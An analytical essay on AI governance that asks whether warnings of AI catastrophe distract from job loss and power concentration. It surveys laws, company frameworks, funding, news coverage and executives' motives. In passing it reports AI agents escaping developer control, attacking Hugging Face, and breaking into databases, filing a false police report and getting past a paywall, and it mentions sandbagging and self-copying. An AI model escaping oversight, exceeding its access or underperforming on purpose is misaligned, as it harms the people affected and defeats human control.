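*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the gap in law. It covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 20, 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on whether it mentioned each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study and set out detailed measures against them. A brief mention could be a sentence or two, while detailed coverage usually meant at least a paragraph with clear procedures.

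| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Misalignment | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

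Experts in the Delphi study gave dangerous capabilities and power centralisation almost the same severity score. Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities nearly six times as often as power centralisation, and 40 of them contain detailed measures on dangerous capabilities, compared with one on power centralisation. These figures are good evidence for critics who say that Washington neglects concentrated economic power.

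The figures fit less well with the claim that extinction has taken over the agenda. Misalignment, which is central to the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, appears in 38 documents, about as many as inequality and employment. Risks from interacting AI agents, the kind of danger that alarmed Amodei in September 2026, appear in only nine. The category of dangerous capabilities includes deception and self-copying, so some concern about AI takeover may be counted there. But discrimination, which critics often say is neglected because of doomsday talk, gets detailed measures in almost as many documents as dangerous capabilities.

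Lawmakers seem to prefer to address risks that resemble something they already regulate, such as computer security, weapons, privacy and discrimination. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which made the classifications, suggests this explanation for a wider set of about 1,000 documents. Power centralisation and the devaluation of human effort also rank near the bottom in that set, as of March 23, 2026. Most of those documents are American too, so they are weak evidence about other countries.

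Counting documents gives a flood-forecasting bill that mentions AI research the same weight as a major executive order, and a bill that never passed the same weight as a law. The archive also leaves out most general laws that affect AI without mentioning it. This matters a great deal for economic harms, because unemployment insurance, employment law and antitrust law apply whether or not a firm uses AI. Governments have no comparable body of existing law for a model that escapes its developer's control, so they may need more new documents on that subject.

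The totals also do not show change over time, so sorting the same documents by year would test displacement better. If the critics are right, the number of new documents on jobs and power should have fallen after May 2023, or at least grown more slowly than the number on other ordinary harms.

### Laws for the most advanced models

California's Senate Bill 53 addresses catastrophic risk from AI and, by definition, excludes economic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

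The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
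- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

If a model let employers dismiss a million people who each earn $70,000, and none of them found other work, the workers would lose $70 billion in the first year, 70 times the law's threshold for property damage. The law would still not treat this as a catastrophe, because lost future wages are not property damage, thousands of separate decisions by employers are not a single incident, and replacing workers is not on the list. The definition also would not cover a company's use of its models to dominate a market.

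Legislators who use a narrow definition in one law can still address other harms. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). SB 53 itself, though focused on catastrophe, includes modest measures against market concentration. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could make researchers and small firms less dependent on the largest cloud companies. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which reduces the risk that safety rules will protect large firms from small competitors.

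The European Union leaves more room for economic harms. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it should manage "systemic" risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), these companies must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include threats to economic security and risks from the concentration of power.

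A signatory could consider mass unemployment and decide that it is not a systemic risk. A systemic risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, be able to spread widely and be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Job loss would have most difficulty meeting the last condition, because employers might replace staff with cheaper, older models. A slow economic harm could still count, because the code lists high velocity as a contributing characteristic, not a requirement.

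The code is only part of EU law. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) explains that the AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The high-risk level includes systems that employers use to choose or manage staff. Those rules protect people from bad decisions by an AI system at work, but not from losing work to it.

### Company safety frameworks

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangers to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

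Mass job loss could meet the first three criteria, because it is plausible, governments measure employment every month, and losing millions of jobs would be severe. It is less likely to count as novel, since machines have replaced workers for centuries. The last criterion, that a harm be immediate or irreversible, excludes many gradual harms, such as a fall in employment that takes ten years and later reverses. Gradual disempowerment would be irreversible, but a developer would struggle to measure it by testing a model before release.

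The current list reflects these criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names further capabilities for research, including a model's ability to copy itself and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The company handles political persuasion outside the framework, partly by limiting the use of its tools for campaigns or lobbying. OpenAI can therefore remove a harm from the framework and still address it, though the controls may then be weaker.

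OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since adopted California's thresholds for a catastrophe, which are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code, and said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies follow a similar design, with risk levels that depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. *The Human Utility Factor* calls the lack of protection against economic damage a "socioeconomic protection gap" and attributes it to a focus on individual models instead of the stability of society. I agree, but the focus has a practical reason. A company can test whether its model helps someone make a virus, but no test of the model alone can show how many people employers will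 lay off because of it.

The focus on models also affects enforcement. *The Human Utility Factor* describes internal review boards as the only check on whether companies follow these policies. That is no longer true in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks on catastrophic risk and creates civil penalties for violations. The law does not enforce anything a company says about jobs.

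### Money and research

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, tried to measure displacement in late 2023. He looked at policy, internet searches, social media followers and grants, and found little sign that people working on present harms had lost anything because of the attention to extinction risk.

Some of the clearest figures concern grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

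These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some decisions may have predated the statement. Funding might also have grown faster without the statement. A proper test would need total funding for both kinds of work over several years, including public money, rather than a few grants from 2023.

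Grunewald's analysis of Google searches has similar limits. When interest in existential risk was higher, so was interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, but interest in AI and copyright was lower. Most of the other links were too weak to distinguish from zero. He had to assume that nothing outside his model affected both subjects, which he admitted was unrealistic. He also did not examine searches about unemployment or wages.

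Researchers also still study economic power. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) breaks down research on responsible AI by topic. The concentration of AI power has a larger share than advances in dual-use capabilities, which can be used for good or harm, while economic inequality has a much smaller share than concentrated power. A critic could fairly say that researchers neglect inequality, but the prominence of concentrated power suggests that an interest in catastrophe does not fully explain that neglect.

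### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 25.3% covered economic risks, such as job loss and financial instability, which is about three and a half times the 7.2% that covered existential risks.

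The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the harms. In a sample they checked, GPT-4o had put about 15% of the harms in a clearly wrong category. Errors at that rate could change the percentages, but they would have to be very lopsided to reverse the order.

The same three researchers found a similar pattern in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries over the same period. In the US, 37.3% of articles about AI's negative effects dealt with socioeconomic or environmental harm. Another 20% dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes ordinary chatbot errors as well as extinction. The two studies draw on the same news database, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

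Existential risk was thus a minority subject in the press even in the period that includes the 2023 extinction statement. The articles stop two years before Mollick said, in November 2026, that existential risk is "stealing all the attention", so they conflict with his remark only if he meant those earlier years. An average over almost three years also hides short bursts of coverage and gives a front-page story the same weight as a brief item, and many paywalled articles are missing. A count of coverage before and after September 2026 would be far more relevant to the present complaint.

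### Other causes of weak laws on jobs and power

Lawmakers might have done little about jobs and monopoly even if extinction had never entered the debate. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which predates the recent warnings, reviewed ethical guidelines for AI and found that none discussed existential threats. Almost none dealt with the hidden social and environmental costs of AI systems either, and the AI community tended to ignore problems such as low wages and poor working conditions. Talk of extinction can't have pushed these subjects out of guidelines that never mentioned it. The guidelines were voluntary, however, and a legislature may behave differently.

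Economic harms are also hard to legislate on. Hung and colleagues point out that these harms raise questions about who should get what, and that interested groups rarely agree on the answers. The harms often build up indirectly, and it may be unclear who is responsible. A tax on automation would have powerful opponents, whereas everyone can agree that a model should not help terrorists. Bills can move slowly even without such opposition. Several of the laws in the federal collection took more than a year to pass, and one took 664 days.

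Lobbying is another possible cause. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues wrote that AI companies should bear far more responsibility if they continue to undermine regulation, including through lobbying. Companies may resist both safety and labour laws, so lobbying could weaken both without one displacing the other. Bills about catastrophe can fail too, as SB 1047 did when it was vetoed.

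Elections also affect AI policy. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as safety. Allaham and colleagues note that President Donald Trump later rescinded it. The change of president therefore ended the order's provisions on ordinary harms along with those on safety.

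None of this rules out displacement. Attention to catastrophe could add to the effects of lobbying and deadlock. Researchers could test this by comparing similar states or countries where legislators spent very different amounts of time on catastrophe, to see whether their laws on employment and competition developed differently.

### Sanders and the case for mutual support

Concern about catastrophe might instead help people who worry about jobs, by making AI a more urgent political subject. For example, supporters of SB 53 included the Service Employees International Union as well as groups worried about AI escaping control, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The union's members could lose work to AI, but it evidently did not see a law about catastrophe as competing with its own concerns.

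After Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that forecasts of extinction can guide policy, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought it was mistaken about advocacy groups and public policy as well as individual opinion. He said that since Biden's order, people concerned with AI safety and people concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

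Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont combines economic and catastrophic concerns about AI more openly than most politicians. In autumn 2025 he released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. In February 2026 he told the Senate that, according to some very knowledgeable people, superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence. He then met Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Both Sanders and Yudkowsky support a moratorium on building data centres. This account comes from a critic, Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, published by the Law and Political Economy Project.

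The moratorium could serve both concerns, because fewer data centres could slow the training of more powerful models and limit how quickly employers replace workers. Other policies divide the two groups because they address only one concern. Retraining would help people who lose their jobs, and a safety test might prevent a disaster. An alliance is therefore likely to work best on measures that slow AI down or make companies more accountable.

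Scherer objects that Sanders has accepted the industry's story about how powerful AI will be. He considers fears of mass job loss just as speculative as fears of extinction, and notes that the figure of 97 million came from asking ChatGPT to analyse job descriptions. He thinks politicians should worry about a financial bubble instead. He reports that large technology companies were expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, much of it with borrowed money, and that eight of them made up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index.

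His criticism of the 97 million figure is fair, since a chatbot's estimate of which jobs AI could do is not a forecast of how many will disappear. Later evidence has badly weakened his case against AI's abilities. He argues that language models inevitably make errors and that linking them into agents often makes the errors worse. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 show that a system can be reliable even if its parts make mistakes, at least where the result can be checked.

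The warning about a bubble does not depend on that argument. As Scherer says, a crash could follow even if AI transforms the economy, if the change is slower than investors expect and the loans come due first. Many people would then lose their jobs for reasons other than automation, and laws designed for automation might do little to help them.

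## Whether companies use talk of catastrophe as a distraction

Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from jobs is a separate question from whether companies intend it to. Many critics say that AI companies do intend it, or at least benefit from it. Alexander lists three versions of this accusation and rejects them all. In the first, warnings advertise the product, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone must also be capable enough to do a firm's accounts. In the second, coverage of extinction leaves less space for coverage of problems such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. If AI seems too dangerous for most firms to build, a government may allow only a few large ones to build it.

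Each accusation predicts something different:

| Accusation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Warnings advertise AI | Investors and customers respond well, and the companies with most to sell give the most warnings |
| Warnings distract from present harms | Companies warn most when those harms draw criticism, and say little about the harms themselves |
| Warnings shut out competitors | Companies support strict rules that hurt rivals more than themselves |

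A company can also benefit from talk of catastrophe without planning to. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists publicity, favourable rules, investment and easier recruitment among the benefits of talking about existential risk. It adds that well-meaning academics and charities can promote the companies' interests by accident.

### Gebru, Lennard and Ball

Timnit Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026 for her work on AI's harms, makes both the advertising and the capture accusations. She told Democracy Now! that Musk, Altman and Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable systems. She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws.

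Gebru describes capture through weak rules that bind nobody, rather than the strict rules, too demanding for small firms, that Alexander has in mind. Some recent evidence supports her. President Trump and AI executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards on September 29, 2026, two days before the interview, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). Voluntary standards exclude no competitor, but they can help companies argue that they don't need a binding law. The link between this deal and warnings of extinction is less clear, since Zuckerberg, who had pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, also stood beside Trump at the announcement.

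Her contrast between faulty systems and dangerous ones is too sharp, because a system can be both. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreliable, in that they did something nobody had asked for, but they did it competently.

Lennard thinks it is a waste of time to guess what the executives believe. She finds the timing of their warnings suspicious because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. But the executives may have been responding to other events. OpenAI's agents had escaped in July, and Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". A company is unlikely to plan a publicity campaign that starts with a former employee attacking it.

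Ball's argument does not depend on a plot either. His essay in Prospect argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose technology nobody else can understand, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it themselves. In his September column he wrote that Coxon and Hubinger had acted in good faith, though he thought alarmism "might even become a kind of salesmanship". Richard Seymour is blunter in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), where he interprets the insiders' warnings as a claim that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment.

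Ball also complains that the language of these warnings shifts responsibility, which is easier to check. News reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". A report that OpenAI commissioned from an outside agency described agents carrying out "workstreams" and "R&D projects". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich told Ball that nobody had described the corporations as the investigators in charge, with rules of conduct to follow. The wording matters for liability because a court may treat an incident blamed on a machine that ran wild differently from one blamed on engineers who left the safeguards off.

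### Alexander's reply

Alexander answers that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. This is good evidence that the fear exists well beyond the companies, but Alexander doesn't show that it is equally strong there, because he gives no separate figures for researchers inside and outside them.

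The rest of his evidence on this point is a list of individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, both began warning about AI in 2023, either full-time or as activists. The third, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

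Alexander chose these people because they had spoken out, so their views don't show what a typical expert or former employee thinks. People who leave an AI company without worries rarely make the news. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely. Still, a few cases are enough to refute the claim that people give these warnings only for profit. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares, which is hard to explain as an attempt to advertise his former employer.

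Alexander also argues that company leaders held these fears before they had companies. He has a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not then work in technology, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

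These records make it very unlikely that Amodei invented the danger, or the idea of a coordinated slowdown, to help Anthropic in 2026. We can infer much less from them about why he chose to emphasise the danger that September. A person can hold a belief sincerely and still examine it less carefully once it becomes profitable. The records also concern only Amodei. Altman made a similar early statement in a February 2015 blog post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But his post is weaker evidence than Amodei's records because he helped found OpenAI that same year.

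Because the executives keep building the technology they say they fear, some people doubt their sincerity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it is natural to wonder whether such people belong to a death cult. He then describes "plan C", a strategy that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can to get ahead of reckless rivals, then use the lead to make it safe before releasing it.

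Buterin dislikes plan C because it assumes that its supporters are "the good guys" and concludes that they should build AI first. That is also a very convenient belief for the owner of an AI company. But someone who sincerely held it could be terrified of AI and still race to build it, so the racing is weak evidence of bad faith. The more serious problem may therefore be sincere people whose fears lead them to seek more power, and accusing companies of hypocrisy would not address that.

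Finally, Alexander says that these plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. Companies sometimes adopt bad plans, so his point doesn't rule out a plot. But it raises the question of whether the warnings have hurt or helped the companies, which evidence can help answer.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the distraction argument into formal steps. Their version concerns the effects of the talk, whatever anyone intends:

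1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives dominate debates on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI.

Therefore, it distracts people from those harms.

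The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect in the first premise, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth, and suggest that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Their explanation is more plausible, though nobody has measured it either. A critic could answer that ChatGPT started the boom and the warnings kept it going. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* proposed that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to own it, which is one way the warnings might sustain investment. Even so, more investment need not distract anyone from present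 problems, since some of the money could pay for work on them.

The critics' best argument is that executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives are prominent and that their calls for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but think this prominence comes from money and power the executives already had. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies used their influence to play risks down. Critics can reply that frightening warnings may add to executives' existing power. A rich executive can already get a meeting with a minister, and seeming to understand a threat to humanity may also let that executive set the agenda.

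Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. Their example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This is weak evidence, because Google could hardly ignore such a public embarrassment. They also cite whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI's contracts stopped staff from telling regulators about safety risks, and infer that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company trying to distract people might well silence its staff about specific faults while its chief executive talked about extinction in general terms.

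Swoboda and colleagues base their argument about politics partly on Governor Newsom's decisions in 2024, when he signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, which focuses on catastrophic risk. That slightly strengthens the critics' case, though he also signed many other AI laws at the time.

The second premise fails if attention can grow. Swoboda and colleagues argue that it often can, and that some rules on current AI would also reduce future dangers. They accept that people may have to choose between current and future problems in particular cases. For example, someone worried about discrimination might want companies to remove biased text from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to reduce the danger. Overall, they judge the claims about distraction "largely unsupported".

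Their reconstruction makes the critics' position harder to defend than necessary. Read literally, the first premise is false if even one of the four effects is missing. A critic could drop three of them and argue only that executives who warn of catastrophe gain too much say over AI policy, and that they use it to keep existing laws from applying to them. This narrower argument is close to Gebru's, but it still needs evidence that the warnings themselves increase the executives' influence.

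### What the warnings have cost

Most of the biggest sellers of AI have played down fears about it for years, which they would be unlikely to do if fear helped sell it. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Altman became more optimistic as OpenAI grew, and said in November 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct. A small company with little but its reputation might gain more from sounding dangerous, but OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer small.

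The stock market provided a more direct test on September 14, 2026, the first trading day after the executives called for slower development. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, its rival AMD fell 4% and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index fell 147 points, or about 0.5%.

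These losses are evidence against the simplest advertising theory, but they fell mostly on companies that had not given the warnings. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose that day. Investors were starting to separate companies that depend on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose chief had joined the call. If all the rivals slowed down together, they could all save money, a motive that none of the three accusations includes. That motive can't be the whole explanation, since Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown even though Meta's shares rose. Investors were also reacting to a proposal to slow down, and might have responded differently to a warning alone.

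Companies' warnings can also be used as evidence against them in court. On November 12, 2026, four groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models. According to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), the groups relied on concerns "voiced by the companies' own leaders". An executive who has said that a product might kill everyone will find it hard to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

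The plaintiffs are suing under a California law against unfair competition, and they have evidence besides the executives' words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape of hundreds of OpenAI's agents, then lists other cases in which AI agents acted without human control. These agents tried to break into a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

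The lawsuit counts against the idea that talk of extinction keeps critics busy and harmless. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer groups, the kind of critics a distraction should have worked on. The plaintiffs also sued Meta, so Zuckerberg's more relaxed attitude did not protect his company. But the lawsuit is weak evidence of what executives wanted in September, because they may not have expected it. There is no judgment yet, and so far the case has brought the companies mainly legal fees and bad publicity.

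A company could also show that it means its warnings by giving something up. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was restraining its own work. That changed on November 30, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in a race, though a smaller one for a company that is ahead.

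### What the companies have gained

The clearest gain for companies is access to officials. On September 23, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, and six days later AI executives were at the White House for the voluntary standards. Lennard adds that the people who profit from AI will probably also profit from any investment in making it safe. For example, a company that sells a model can also charge for the monitoring it requires.

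There is less evidence that companies have used fear to exclude competitors. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks that Newsom vetoed. If they had wanted expensive rules to drive out small rivals, they could have supported it. SB 53, which became law, places lighter requirements on small developers. Gebru's version fits this record better, because companies that prefer self-regulation should oppose binding bills and sign voluntary standards, as several have done.

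Safety policy can concentrate the AI industry even if no company intends it to. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), by Matthew Petti, argues that fear of superintelligence is already driving decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands. That criticism would be just as serious if every executive were honest. Lawmakers can respond to it by adding exemptions or outside audits to the rules, whereas an argument about motives doesn't identify any rule to change.

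People who accuse the companies can have interests too. After Coxon resigned, many posts on X claimed that warnings about AI were a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated were promoting this claim, though he accepts that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. His argument doesn't apply to Gebru or Lennard, who want more regulation. But if a warning is suspect because somebody profits from it, the claim of a paid campaign is suspect for the same reason.

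### What a motive can and cannot show

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the roof is about to collapse. The roofer would profit from the repair, so the homeowner has good reason to want a second opinion. But the roofer's financial interest doesn't change the condition of the roof, which may well be rotten.

Probability can make this more exact. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a reader gives a serious danger from AI a 5% chance before hearing an executive's warning. Suppose also that the executive would certainly be more likely than not to warn if the danger were real, with a probability of 80%. The reader's new estimate then depends on how likely the executive would be to give the same warning if there were no danger:

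| Executive's interest | Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Loses by warning | 5% | 46% |
| Neither gains nor loses | 20% | 17% |
| Gains by warning | 80% | 5% |

In the middle row, the warning is four times as likely if the danger is real (80% ÷ 20%), so the reader's initial odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, or 17%. In the last row, the executive would say the same thing either way, so the warning carries no information and the estimate stays at 5%. A motive can make a warning uninformative, but to go below 5%, the reader would need some reason to think that executives warn more often when there is no danger than when there is.

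Real executives both gain and lose from their warnings, so they fall somewhere between the top and bottom rows. A reader also shouldn't repeat the calculation for each new person who gives a warning. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all worked at Anthropic and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so their three warnings are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

The same reasoning applies to those who defend the warnings. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. This affiliation is a reason to check the paper's treatment of the distraction argument closely, but not to reject it, because anyone can examine its premises and evidence.

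Marcus rejects the prediction of extinction but values Coxon's account, because Coxon spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and can say what people there think. Coxon's account is therefore good evidence of what his colleagues fear, but not of whether they are right. Judging that takes evidence that does not depend on anyone's word, such as logs showing what OpenAI's agents did in July and whether the engineers could have stopped them.
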